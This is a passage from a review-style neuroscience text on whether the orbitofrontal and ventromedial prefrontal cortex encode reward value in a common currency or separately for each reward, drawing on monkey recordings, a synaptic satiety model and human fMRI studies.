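The OFC neuron described in the first section, which stopped responding to glucose but not to blackcurrant juice, comes from experiments by Rolls, Sienkiewicz and Yaxley (1989). They found this pattern in seven experiments with glucose. In two others the monkey filled up on fruit juice, and the neuron lost its response to the juice but not to glucose. The loss therefore depended on what the monkey had drunk. Yaxley, Rolls and Sienkiewicz (1988) had already found that satiety did not change the responses of neurons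 in the insula, part of the primary taste cortex.

Critchley and Rolls (1996), in *Hunger and Satiety Modify the Responses of Olfactory and Visual Neurons*, extended the test to the smell and sight of food. They held scented cotton buds under the noses of three macaques, or showed them pieces of fruit and syringes of juice, before and after the monkeys filled up on one food (usually blackcurrant juice). Seven of nine odour neurons and eight of nine sight neurons lost some or all of their response to that food, while their responses to other things changed significantly less. In the eight neurons in each group that changed most clearly, the response to the eaten food fell on average to 30 per cent of its original size.

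One neuron fired at 26.7 spikes per second to the odour of blackcurrant and 29 to the odour of banana. After the monkey had drunk its fill of blackcurrant juice, the neuron's response to blackcurrant fell to 17, its rate with no odour, and its response to banana rose to 36. Another neuron responded to the sight of both a syringe of blackcurrant juice and pieces of apple. After the monkey had drunk 125 ml of the juice, this neuron responded only to the apple.

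In three of the odour neurons, however, the loss of response spread partly to other food odours. Another neuron responded to the sight, smell and taste of several foods. After the monkey filled up on blackcurrant juice, this neuron responded less to the sight and smell of banana but much more to its taste. Satiety seems to act separately on the different inputs to a neuron, since a change to one stored value for banana should have changed all three responses in the same direction.

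In these experiments, the same neurons often encoded the value of several foods. But Critchley and Rolls rated the monkeys' eagerness only for the food being fed to satiety, so it is unclear whether the rise from 29 to 36 spikes reflected a greater desire for banana. They also did not match the foods in value, so they could not test for equal scaling.

### A synapse that tires

Rolls, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation*, explain these results by changes at the synapses, the junctions where input neurons release a chemical transmitter onto OFC neurons. They rule out exhaustion of the OFC neuron itself because it still responds to other foods, and they rule out a change in the input neurons because satiety doesn't alter their firing.

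In their model, each spike uses up one ten-thousandth of the transmitter remaining at a synapse, and the synapse slowly replaces what it has lost. If x is the fraction of transmitter remaining and r is the firing rate of the input neuron, then on average

dx/dt = (1 − x)/2000 − 0.0001 × r × x,

with time in seconds. The first term is the recovery and the second the depletion. This table gives the strength of a synapse at two firing rates, calculated from the equation.

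| Time since the food appeared | Input fires at 10 spikes per second | Input fires at 40 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 100 seconds | 91% | 68% |
| 200 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| 400 seconds | 70% | 26% |

Rolls and his co-authors simulated two foods, each represented by its own set of ten input neurons. Both sets connected to the same ten value neurons. The value neurons' firing gradually declined while the first food was present for 400 seconds. It jumped back up when the second food replaced the first, because the synapses from the second food's input neurons had not yet weakened.

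The model also includes a faster process that strengthens a synapse at the start of a burst of activity. This raised the response to each food for about the first six seconds. The psychologist Donald Hebb called the corresponding effect on appetite the salted nut phenomenon, because eating one nut makes people want another.

The simulation shows that tiring synapses could produce reward-specific satiety, but not that they do. Rolls and colleagues chose the rates of depletion and recovery to match the time that satiety takes to develop, so the match is not independent evidence. They also overlooked inhibition when eliminating other explanations. Other neurons could suppress the response to one food without changing either the value neuron or its usual inputs.

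Some evidence does fit the model. Smelling a food for about as long as a meal lasts makes its smell less pleasant, even if the person eats nothing, which suggests that prolonged stimulation is enough to cause the effect. But Rolls and his co-authors describe an effect that their model doesn't reproduce. After a monkey has had enough of one food, a taste of another can briefly restore the response to the first. In the model the two foods use separate synapses, so tasting the second shouldn't restore the response to the first.

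The model explains only part of how need affects value. A synapse that had fallen to 26 per cent of its strength would recover to about 98 per cent within two hours if its input stayed silent. But a monkey without water keeps getting thirstier for much longer, and water becomes more valuable to it, so some other signal must produce this increase. Rolls and his co-authors likewise hold that signals from the gut are needed to end a meal.

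### One neuron, several rewards

The ten value neurons in the simulation respond to both foods. Their firing rate reflects how much the current food is worth, but their output does not identify the food. The model keeps the foods separate in the synapses and combines them in the neurons' output. By itself, that output is a common currency for the two foods, although Rolls rejects a common currency in the OFC.

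He can reply that real OFC neurons differ in the foods they respond to. The odour neuron that responded to blackcurrant and banana barely responded to mango. According to Rolls and his co-authors, some OFC neurons respond to any sight that signals food, while others respond only to particular objects that signal it. If another neuron responded to banana and mango but not to blackcurrant, the responses of the two neurons together would show which of the three foods was present, as with the mixed pair in the first section.

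The evidence for reward-specific value is that different neurons respond to different rewards. Reward-specific satiety is not evidence for it, because a neuron that responds to every food could also show this satiety.

### Bundles of two juices

A neuron that adds up several inputs is well suited to encoding the value of a bundle. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested whether OFC neurons encode this value in their 2019 study of indifference curves. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a bundle of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. A neuron that tracks bundle value should respond equally to both. It should also respond more to any bundle the monkey prefers (or less, if its firing falls with value), even if that bundle contains less of one juice.

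Of 391 orbitofrontal neurons tested while monkeys chose between two bundles containing juice, 152 carried value for both juices, and their responses followed the monkeys' indifference curves. A separate group of 223 neurons tracked the amount of only one juice. When the experimenters combined the responses of these single-juice neurons, the result also followed the indifference curves, though slightly less closely.

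The responses of neurons that encoded the value of whole bundles revealed little about what was in them. A decoder trained on these responses could distinguish bundles on different indifference curves more than 80 per cent of the time but could not distinguish bundles on the same curve. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates*, a later summary of this work, reports that as few as ten neurons were enough to predict choices with 80 per cent accuracy. The experimenters had selected the neurons partly because they responded alike to all the bundles on a curve, so the decoder was almost guaranteed to fail to distinguish those bundles. Unselected neurons gave the same result, even though some of them tracked only grape juice and should fire more for a bundle rich in grape than for an equally good one rich in blackcurrant. The decoder probably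 wasn't sensitive enough to detect this difference.

These bundle neurons come close to a common currency for drinks, but they may not contribute to the choice. Of the 152 neurons, 69 tracked the value of the chosen bundle, alone or relative to the other bundle, and 39 tracked the value of the bundle the monkey rejected. Both signals depend on a choice already made. The experimenters could not look for offer value neurons because both bundles contained the same two juices and had similar symbols.

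### Satiety during choice

In 2021, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues followed 98 chosen value neurons as monkeys became satiated. At the start of one session, 0.3 ml of grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice to the monkey. As the monkey drank, grape juice lost value faster than blackcurrant juice.

One neuron's peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75 per cent, from 15.2 to 3.8 spikes per second, while its peak response to the largest amount of blackcurrant fell by only 29 per cent. Its response also no longer varied with the amount of grape juice. This is expected if the brain adjusts the value of each juice separately before adding the values together, as it would have to do to revise the value of the melon in the earlier example.

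The next table compares the monkey's choices with the responses of the neurons tested with grape and blackcurrant. Each number is the value of a millilitre of blackcurrant divided by that of a millilitre of grape, calculated from the angles that Pastor-Bernier and his co-authors report.

| | Before satiety | During satiety |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, when the other bundle was empty | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| Neurons, when the other bundle was empty | 0.70 | 1.9 |
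| Choices, when both bundles held juice | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Neurons, when both bundles held juice | 0.78 | 1.0 |

On average, the neurons' exchange rate moved in the same direction as the monkey's. Single neurons were less consistent. Although 82 of the 98 neurons changed with satiety, many did not change in the direction a loss of value predicts. Of the 70 neurons tested with juice in both bundles, 25 changed in that direction, 30 changed in the opposite direction and 15 did not change. The averages are therefore better evidence than the count of 82.

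The neurons' responses also became weaker overall. Pastor-Bernier and his co-authors attribute this to general satiety, which can reduce arousal and attention as well as pleasure. Their choice test cannot detect general satiety, because the monkey's preferences need not change if both juices lose value together. They cite recordings by Sebastien Bouret and Barry Richmond in which general satiety affected vmPFC neurons more than OFC neurons. General satiety should weaken a general value signal, because everything on offer loses value, but it should also weaken a signal that tracks arousal.

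### Juice and the sight of other monkeys

Two juices are similar enough that a neuron could respond to them as one kind of reward. In *Social signals in primate orbitofrontal cortex* (2012), Karli Watson and Michael Platt compared juice with a very different reward, pictures of other monkeys. Their monkeys chose between an amount of juice alone and a different amount that came with a picture. These choices were used to measure how much juice each kind of picture was worth to the monkeys.

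OFC neurons distinguished faces from pictures of females' hindquarters, and the faces of dominant monkeys from those of subordinates. Their firing was related to how much the monkeys valued the pictures and how long they kept looking. But far more neurons responded to the kind of picture than to the amount of juice, even though juice influenced the monkeys' choices more. Many of the neurons that responded to pictures therefore carried no detectable signal for the value of juice. If the OFC mainly represented value in a common currency, juice should have influenced the neurons more than the pictures did, as it influenced choice.

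Some of the neurons may not have been tracking the value of the pictures, either. As the review *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank* points out, the monkeys saw only familiar faces, so the neurons might have responded to known rank or to some facial feature that dominant monkeys share. Dominant faces may also attract more attention. *Neurons in primate prefrontal cortex signal valuable social information during natural viewing* (Adams, Ong and colleagues, 2021) used more natural scenes from five-second videos of monkeys at a field site and found social signals in both the OFC and the lateral prefrontal cortex. To show that such signals belong to a common currency, experimenters would have to find that the same neurons respond just as strongly to an amount of juice of equal value.

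### Water and advance information

In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes in decisions motivated by curiosity* (2015), Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin offered monkeys gambles for water. Some gambles came with an early signal that revealed whether the monkey had won. The signal could not change the result, but the monkeys accepted less water to see it. When choosing, they combined the value of the information with the value of the water.

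OFC neurons showed no systematic tendency to combine the values of water and information. A neuron's response to more water did not predict its response to information. Four imaginary neurons show how such a code could work. Each number is the change in a neuron's firing rate for one extra unit of value.

| Neuron | Water | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
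| 4 | −1 | −1 |

All four neurons respond to both rewards, but they have no shared code. A decoder trained on water would add the first two rates and subtract the last two. For a unit of water it would get 4, and for a unit of information it would get 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

A downstream neuron could still combine the two rewards. If it subtracted neuron 4's rate from neuron 1's, the result would be 2 for one unit of either reward. Some neurons will have matching responses to water and information by chance, so an experimenter who recorded only neuron 1 might conclude that the OFC adds the two.

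This raises a doubt about the bundle neurons, which Pastor-Bernier and his co-authors selected for responding to both juices in the right way. But chance alone would not make the neurons' exchange rates follow the monkey's. The two rates had a correlation of 0.37 across tests in the 2019 experiment and 0.60 during satiety in the 2021 experiment. So the bundle neurons probably do combine the juices. Pastor-Bernier and Blanchard both recorded from area 13, in the central part of the OFC, so location is unlikely to explain their different results. Neurons there may combine two drinks more readily than they combine a drink with information, although the two groups also analysed their recordings differently.

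In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that single neurons in the lateral habenula tracked the combined value of information and reward. The lateral habenula is a small structure deep in the brain that influences dopamine neurons. The activity of its neurons predicted the monkeys' choices, and interfering with that activity changed those choices. Neurons in areas that send signals to the habenula mostly carried parts of the combined value rather than the total.

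This is some of the best evidence that a single neuron can encode the value of very different rewards and help determine a choice. It supports Sripada's claim that the brain uses a common currency, but it does not show that this currency is in the prefrontal cortex. Rolls could accept the result and still maintain that the OFC represents the values of different rewards separately.

### Reward and punishment

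Sara Morrison and Daniel Salzman compared good and bad outcomes in *The convergence of information about rewarding and aversive stimuli in single neurons* (2009). Their monkeys learned that some pictures predicted a drink and others a puff of air to the face. The monkeys licked before the drink and closed their eyes before the puff, which showed that they had learned what each picture meant.

Many single OFC neurons carried information about both outcomes. Some fired more when the monkey expected something better, and others when it expected something worse. Salience does not easily explain this pattern, but it was harder to rule out in the juice-choice task, which used no punishments.

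The same neurons therefore encoded at least the valence of both outcomes. But the monkeys did not choose between drinks and puffs of air, so the experiment did not measure an exchange rate between them. If 0.2 ml were just enough juice to make a monkey accept one puff, a common-currency neuron should respond to the two together as it does when the monkey receives neither. Morrison and Salzman's results don't show whether OFC neurons would respond this way.

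### Flavour and probability in neighbouring areas

Whether neurons encode common-currency or reward-specific value may also depend on where in the prefrontal cortex they are. Stoll and Rudebeck (2024), in *Dissociable Representations of Decision Variables*, recorded thousands of neurons from eight neighbouring areas in two macaques. The monkeys chose between options that differed in juice flavour and in the probability of getting the juice.

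Two areas of the OFC, 11m/l and 13m, carried the strongest signals about the flavour of the juice the monkey received. In area 12o, which is more lateral, activity was more closely related to reward probability and to whether the reward arrived. Area 12l, in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, was the only area where single neurons combined several attributes while the monkey evaluated its options.

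In a companion paper, *Preferences reveal dissociable encoding across prefrontal-limbic circuits* (2024), Stoll and Rudebeck argue that the brain has at least two systems for valuing such options. The OFC mainly represented flavour, and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex mainly represented probability. The monkeys' juice preferences affected the signals in each area separately. The ventrolateral area also had separate signals for the probability of each flavour, and the difference between these signals reflected how strongly the monkey preferred one flavour to the other.

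Signals for the probability of each flavour are reward-specific, even though they occur outside the areas that represent flavour most strongly. Neurons in area 12l come closer to a common currency because they combine attributes, but a neuron can combine flavour with probability and still respond differently to two juices of equal value. Anatomists disagree about where the OFC ends, and some count area 12 as its lateral part. Under that definition, the OFC contains both the areas that specialise in flavour and the area that combines attributes, so researchers who disagree about "the OFC" may be describing different neurons.

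If several areas compute value separately, their valuations may conflict. Stott and Redish ask whether some irrational choices arise from such conflicts, and how the brain would settle them. One area might assign a higher value to a monkey's preferred juice while another assigned a higher value to a less preferred juice that was more likely to arrive. The brain would then have to compare the strength of the two signals, so it would need a common scale between areas as well as between rewards.

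## Brain imaging in people

Stoll and Rudebeck found different value signals in neighbouring areas of the monkey prefrontal cortex. Scans of people suggest a similar arrangement, with signals for the value of particular rewards on the underside of the frontal lobe and a more general value signal higher up, near the midline. Scans cover the whole brain and let researchers test rewards that mean nothing to monkeys, such as money, but cannot pick out single neurons. Surgeons sometimes record from single neurons in people with epilepsy, but they place the electrodes where treatment requires, which is rarely in these regions.

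### What a scanner measures

When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use. Blood disturbs a magnetic field less when it carries more oxygen, so the fMRI signal from that patch rises slightly and peaks about five seconds after the neural activity. The scanner measures this signal in small cubes of brain called voxels, often 3 mm on each side.

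Researchers look for value signals by giving each trial a number, such as the price a person would pay for the item on the screen, and testing whether a voxel's signal rises with it. In some voxels the signal rises with the value of both food and money. That doesn't show that any neuron responds to both, because some neurons in the voxel could track the value of food and others the value of money. Researchers also usually blur the images by a few millimetres to reduce noise, then average them across people whose brains differ in shape. As a result, signals from neighbouring patches of cortex can end up in the same place on the final map.

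Averaging across the neurons in a voxel can also hide value signals. Some OFC neurons in monkeys fire more as value rises and others fire less, so a voxel that contains both kinds may show little change. The OFC lies just above air-filled sinuses, which distort the magnetic field and weaken the scan's signal. Neurons in the OFC may therefore carry a value signal even when a scan shows none.

### One region, several rewards

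Researchers first looked for a region that responded to the value of many kinds of goods. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. They found that activity in a single area of the vmPFC tracked the value of all three, and concluded that the brain encodes a common currency. These goods were far less alike than two fruit juices, but activity in the same area does not establish that their values are encoded in the same way.

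Overlap does not establish equal scaling either. Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, tested for equal scaling in people who had gone without food and water. The participants made risky choices for money, food and water. Outside the scanner, some choices were between different kinds of reward, and Levy and Glimcher used these to calculate each person's exchange rates. In the scanner, each choice involved only one kind.

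On a common scale, food and money that a participant values equally should produce signals of the same size. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, mainly tracked the value of money. The vmPFC and the striatum tracked both, but Levy and Glimcher found significant evidence of a common scale only in the vmPFC. (The striatum may have one too, since a result that misses significance is not evidence of unequal scaling.)

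People have to learn the value of money. Grabenhorst, De Souza and colleagues (2010) instead compared two rewards that need no learning, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand (*A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards*). They first compared two groups of people from separate studies, then tested both rewards in the same people. In the second test, activity in the same voxels of the ventral prefrontal cortex correlated with how pleasant people found each reward.

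They also fitted a straight line to the relationship between pleasantness and activity for each reward. The slope is the extra signal for each extra point of pleasantness, and the intercept is the signal when the rating is zero. If both lines had a slope of 0.2, but the intercept was 0.1 for taste and 0.3 for warmth, warmth rated 0 would produce the same signal as a taste rated 1. The slopes and intercepts for taste and warmth were very similar, so equally pleasant tastes and warmth produced similar amounts of activity.

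This evidence for equal scaling depends on people rating different rewards on the same scale, but someone who rates both a taste and a warm hand at 2 may mean only that each is very pleasant for its kind. Levy and Glimcher avoided this problem by using trades between rewards. Even Walasek and Brown, who reject a common currency, describe evidence that activity in the posterior vmPFC and OFC tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces.

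### Two readings of the same voxels

Rolls reads the taste and warmth result as evidence for a common scale but not for a common currency. In macaques, he and his colleagues found OFC neurons that respond to some rewards and not others, and a voxel containing many such neurons would still respond to all the rewards. Chib and colleagues read a similar overlap as evidence for a common currency. The average signal would be the same under either reading, so more overlap studies of this kind cannot decide between them.

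A finer test compares the pattern of activity across many voxels, as in cross-reward decoding. The next table gives the extra signal that one unit of value produces in three imaginary voxels. The last column gives the output of a simple decoder that researchers might build from the food trials, which subtracts the signal in voxel 2 from the signal in voxel 1.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Average | Decoder |
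|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmth, same pattern | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmth, different pattern | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average is 2 in every row, so an overlap study would give the same result whichever pattern warmth produced. The decoder works for warmth only if warmth produces the same pattern as food.

Two rewards can produce matching patterns across voxels even if they activate different neurons. For example, voxel 1 might contain 300 neurons that respond only to food and 300 that respond only to warmth, while voxel 2 contains 100 of each and voxel 3 contains 200 of each. The patterns for food and warmth would then match perfectly, although no neuron responded to both. To rule this out, researchers would have to record from single neurons or find a way to make the scan signal depend on which neurons are active.

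Researchers use repetition suppression to try to tell whether the same neurons encode the value of different rewards. A brain region's response usually shrinks when the same thing appears twice in a row, partly because the neurons that responded the first time respond less the second time. A pleasant taste should therefore reduce the response to equally pleasant warmth that follows it if the same neurons encode the value of both, but not if different neurons do. Researchers can also test whether a region encodes which reward it is, by matching two rewards in value and checking whether the response shrinks more when the same reward repeats than when one follows the other.

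### Bidding for snacks, money and trinkets

Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty applied pattern analysis to the question in 2013. They scanned 13 people who bid between €0 and €4 for snacks, sums of money and small consumer items ("trinkets"). In this type of auction, a computer draws a price at random, and the bidder buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them. Someone who values a trinket at €3 but bids €2 misses a bargain if the price is €2.50, and if they bid €4, they overpay if the price is €3.50.

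The researchers trained a decoder to tell high-value from low-value items in one category, then tested it on another. They first removed the overall rise and fall of the signal with value, so the decoder had to use the finer pattern. In a part of the medial prefrontal cortex just above the OFC, the decoder worked for all six combinations of training and test category, such as training on food and testing on money. This area overlapped with the one where the average signal followed value in all three categories.

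Lower down, in the medial OFC, the value codes were specific to a category. A decoder trained on food in a posterior area predicted the value of food but not of the other goods, and one trained on trinkets in a more anterior area predicted only the value of trinkets. The signal was strong enough to decode value within a category, so the failure across categories was not simply due to an absence of signal. The researchers found the same arrangement when they reanalysed data from the earlier experiment by Chib and colleagues.

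The study found no area specific to money. Money can buy many things, so the brain may represent its value only in a general form. A more mundane explanation is that the screen displayed the sums as numbers, whereas participants had to work out what a snack or trinket was worth.

The bidding task complicates the case for a general code. Participants did not press a button when they bid zero, so a decoder could have separated many low-value items from high-value ones by the absence of a movement. Without the zero bids, the general code was significant only at a more lenient threshold, although it also appeared in the older data, where people responded on every trial. Neither check separates value from the bid itself. A person who intends to bid €3 for a snack and €3 for a trinket has the same number in mind, and a pattern for "a high bid" would transfer between the categories just as well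 as a pattern for value. Because the task requires people to convert goods into money, the results are better evidence that the brain can compute a general value than that it does so whenever people choose.

The decoder also only sorted items into high and low value, which it could have done without equal scaling. The experiment is therefore evidence about a shared code but not about equal scaling, which Levy and Glimcher's exchange rates address. Neither experiment established both properties for the same set of rewards.

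### Which reward is on its way

A pattern of brain activity that distinguishes snacks from trinkets may reflect only what they look like. McNamee and his co-authors could distinguish the categories using activity in the central OFC, but also in the visual cortex and many other regions. To find signals for the reward itself, researchers have to separate them from responses to the picture that predicts it.

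In 2013, Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues used repetition suppression to look for reward-specific responses in the OFC. They taught people that certain pictures predicted certain foods, with two pictures for each food, and matched the foods in value. A medial, posterior part of the OFC responded less when two pictures in a row predicted the same food, even if the pictures differed. In a more anterior and lateral part, the effect depended on the particular picture, so that area seemed to represent the link between a picture and a food.

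However, repetition suppression may reflect a neuron's inputs more than its output. In Rolls, Zhang and Feng's model of satiety, the same value neurons respond to two foods, but the synapses for each food weaken separately. If synapses also weaken in this way over a few seconds, repeating a food would reduce the response even of neurons that fire equally for both foods. The experiment by Klein-Flügge and colleagues is therefore good evidence that information about the expected food reaches the OFC, but weaker evidence that different OFC neurons respond to different foods.

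James Howard and colleagues tested value and identity together in 2015. According to *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, a later summary from the same laboratory, they chose a sweet and a savoury food odour that each participant found equally pleasant. They diluted each odour to make a weaker, less pleasant version. Participants learned which symbol predicted each of the four odours and looked at the symbols while being scanned.

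Patterns in the lateral OFC, the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex distinguished the sweet odour from the savoury one. Patterns in the medial OFC represented the value of the expected odour, whichever it was. Identity and value were thus represented side by side, in separate areas. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, a 2021 review, describes the human evidence similarly. Witkowski and colleagues later found patterns for particular expected odours in the left lateral OFC.

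But a strong odour differs from a weak one in intensity as well as pleasantness. An area that represented how strong the next smell would be, whether sweet or savoury, would pass the same test. The two odours were also both food odours, so a pattern common to both might encode the value of food rather than value in general.

In 2010, Guillaume Sescousse and colleagues compared less similar rewards by scanning men who could win either money or a view of an erotic picture. Several regions, including the striatum, responded to the value of both. In the lateral OFC, a posterior area responded to the erotic pictures and an anterior area to the money. This separation is easier to interpret than an overlap, because activity that peaks in different places must come at least partly from different neurons.

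This difference may arise because an erotic picture is rewarding as soon as it appears, whereas money has to be exchanged for rewards later. McNamee and his co-authors found that the signal for food value was stronger towards the back of the medial OFC and the signal for trinket value was stronger towards the front. They suggest that the OFC is organized from biologically basic rewards at the back to more abstract ones at the front. If so, food and erotic pictures might share a code that neither shares with money. Pattern analysis could test this by comparing two basic rewards from different senses, such as taste and warmth.

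### Eating one food to satiety

Satiety changes the value of an odour but not its intensity, so experimenters can use it to separate the two. Rolls describes an experiment with banana and vanilla odours in which the effect of satiety on the human OFC was reward-specific: activity fell for the odour of the food that people had eaten, but not for the other odour. Later experiments confirmed this effect and found no such fall in the primary olfactory cortex, where activity instead correlates with how intense people find a smell. The human results match the macaque recordings from the OFC and the primary taste cortex.

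The scans of banana and vanilla odours have the same limitation as the recordings, because a region whose neurons responded to every food would show the same effect. The scans cannot show whether activity for the two odours differed in anything other than amount.

In 2017, Howard and Thorsten Kahnt combined satiety with pattern analysis. Hungry participants preferred the strong version of both a sweet and a savoury odour. After a meal that matched one of the odours, they tended to switch to its weak version but still chose the strong version of the other. In the lateral posterior OFC, the activity pattern for the odour of the eaten food changed, while that for the other odour stayed much the same. Neuronline's *After a meal foods aren't the same in the orbitofrontal cortex* introduces the experiment to general readers.

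The change in people's choices was related to a change in how closely activity in the OFC and the vmPFC was correlated. This is consistent with the OFC updating the value of a particular reward and the vmPFC then using the result. That sequence fits Rolls's account, in which the vmPFC makes the decision, and Sripada's, in which reward-specific values feed into a common currency, equally well. The correlation also doesn't establish which region influenced the other, which researchers can test more directly by stimulating human orbitofrontal networks.

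### The same money, seen or heard

Several experiments have tested whether a value signal stays the same when the reward is presented through a different sense. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, scanned 26 people as they chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery. Participants read the details of the lottery on some trials and heard them through headphones on others.

The value of each lottery was calculated as p × X^α, where p is the chance of winning, X the prize and α the person's attitude to risk. For someone with an α of 0.5, a 45 per cent chance of 50 shekels has a value of 0.45 × √50 = 3.18, and a sure 10 shekels has a value of √10 = 3.16, so this person should choose each about half the time. A decoder trained on vmPFC activity for written lotteries could predict the value of spoken ones, and vice versa. Activity in auditory areas tracked only the value of spoken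 lotteries, and activity in a higher visual area tracked only the value of written ones.

The reward was money in both cases, so a brain with separate codes for money, food and warmth could produce the same result, as long as its code for money did not depend on how people learned the amount. The same limitation applies to *Converging prefrontal pathways support associative and perceptual features of conditioned stimuli* (2016), which reports a value code in the vmPFC that did not depend on which odour predicted a monetary reward. These codes generalise across the signals that predict a reward, but the experiments did not test whether they also generalise across different kinds of reward.

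In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of code in the frontal lobe. Twenty people chose between two tones, two coloured patterns, or a tone and a pattern, any of which could earn them money. The chances of winning money changed over time, so participants had to track which option had paid recently. A model that gave more weight to recent rewards predicted 74 per cent of their choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

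The vmPFC tracked value whether the option was a sound or a sight. Lateral and posterior parts of the OFC contained separate areas for the value of sounds and the value of sights. These specific value signals disappeared in a control task where people heard and saw the same things but followed instructions to repeat or switch their last choice, so hearing and seeing alone cannot explain the signals.

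Shuster and Levy had found sense-specific signals only in the sensory areas, not in the OFC. The difference may be due to the tasks. A participant can work out what a lottery is worth from the two numbers given, but someone who learns from wins and losses must remember which sound or sight has led to wins. If so, the OFC separates values by sense when learning requires it. Dang and colleagues also modelled how the regions influence one another, and the best-fitting model had signals running in both directions between the sensory areas, the OFC and the vmPFC.

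These OFC signals were specific to a kind of stimulus, and the reward was again always money, so the signals are not quite the reward-specific values that Rolls describes. A neuron that encodes the value of blackcurrant juice should respond to both a picture of the juice and its smell, since both predict the same reward.

Decoding from one sense to another can even succeed because of shared identity instead of value. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* (2025) compared tastes with odours that reach the nose from the back of the mouth during eating. In the insula, a taste and its associated odour evoked similar activity patterns, and decoding between the two also worked in the OFC. Such decoding could work because the taste and odour belong to the same flavour, even if the patterns carried no information about how much people liked it.

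### Value or importance

Every experiment so far used rewards, so a general signal might reflect how important an item is rather than how good it is. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, included punishments to separate the two. Eighteen people saw shapes that predicted pleasant faces, electric shocks, or gains or losses of money, and rated each shape's pleasantness from 1 to 9.

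The rating measured value, and the square of its distance from 5, the neutral point, measured importance. A shape that predicted a large sum and was rated 9 had an importance of (9 − 5)² = 16. A shape that predicted a strong shock and was rated 1 also had an importance of 16, although its value was the lowest possible. The signal in the vmPFC followed value but not importance. The signal in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, followed both, so this region is a poor place to look for a pure value signal.

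This removes one objection to the overlap studies, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons encode the value of different outcomes, because the value signal in the vmPFC was again an average over voxels. Zhang and colleagues also found that finer patterns of activity in the vmPFC distinguished the four kinds of outcome. A region that contains a general value signal can therefore also carry information about which reward or punishment is coming. Researchers have made similar comparisons across sights and tastes in imaging studies of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

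### Where general and specific codes appear

The best-supported finding is that activity in the vmPFC rises with the value of many kinds of reward. Different laboratories have found this with snacks, trinkets, money and faces, and an item's importance does not explain it. There is much less evidence that different rewards share a pattern of activity there, and it comes mainly from McNamee's 13 participants and Howard's experiment with two food odours. Scans cannot rule out that separate neurons for each reward are mixed in the same proportions throughout the region.

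Specific codes appear mostly in the OFC, but researchers disagree about which part. McNamee and his co-authors found their codes for food and trinkets in the medial OFC, and the general code above it. Klein-Flügge and colleagues also found signals for particular foods in the medial OFC. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* nonetheless cites McNamee's results alongside Howard's as evidence that the lateral OFC represents the values of specific kinds of reward and the medial OFC a general value. Some of the disagreement may come from naming, since McNamee's group counts the medial OFC as part of the vmPFC. The results may also differ because Howard's two odours were more alike than a snack and a trinket, so a code for the value of food in the medial OFC would have looked general in his experiment and specific in McNamee's.

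Zhang and colleagues' results fit a strict division even less well. Their whole-brain search found a value signal spanning rewards and punishments in the lateral OFC, where other studies found specific codes. Because the signal is an average over many neurons, it could come from intermingled neurons with different preferences, so Rolls can accept the result.

A shared pattern in the vmPFC would be harder for him to accept if it represented an option's value before the choice. He thinks the decision is made there, and a decision network with one pool of neurons for each option, rather than for each reward, would also respond similarly to different rewards. Scans are too slow to separate that network's inputs from its result. A bid or a choice takes two or three seconds, and the blood-oxygen signal takes about five to peak, so activity from before and after the decision overlaps in the scan.

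## Lesions, inactivation and electrical stimulation

Recordings and scans show that activity in the OFC follows value, but they don't show that the brain uses this activity to choose. In an interview about *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a 2020 stimulation study, Padoa-Schioppa says that value also matters for learning, attention and emotion, so a value signal might serve one of those instead.

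Researchers test whether a neural signal affects choices by altering it and seeing whether choices change. They can remove a brain area (a lesion), silence it for hours with a drug, or silence it for seconds with light after making some of its neurons light-sensitive (optogenetics). If choices get worse, the area probably contributed to them. If they do not, the area may be unnecessary, or other areas may have compensated for its loss. Electrical stimulation adds spikes, which tests whether extra activity affects choices as extra value would. It cannot show that an area is necessary, because false signals might disturb a choice that the animal could have made without the area.

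### Adding value with an electric current

In one visual area, neighbouring neurons respond to movement in the same direction, so a weak current there makes monkeys more likely to report that direction. But in the OFC, neurons for juice A and juice B are intermixed, so a current excites both.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) solved this problem with range adaptation. Offer value neurons adapt to the range of values of their own juice, so a few extra spikes represent more value when that range is wide. Suppose one drop of A is worth three drops of B, the neurons for each juice can raise their firing by up to 30 spikes per second, and a current adds 3 spikes per second. That is a tenth of their firing range, so it should raise the value of each juice by a tenth of that juice's range of values. The table uses one drop of B as the unit.

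| Range of A's value | Range of B's value | Added to A | Added to B | Exchange rate with the current on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0 to 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1A = 3.6B |
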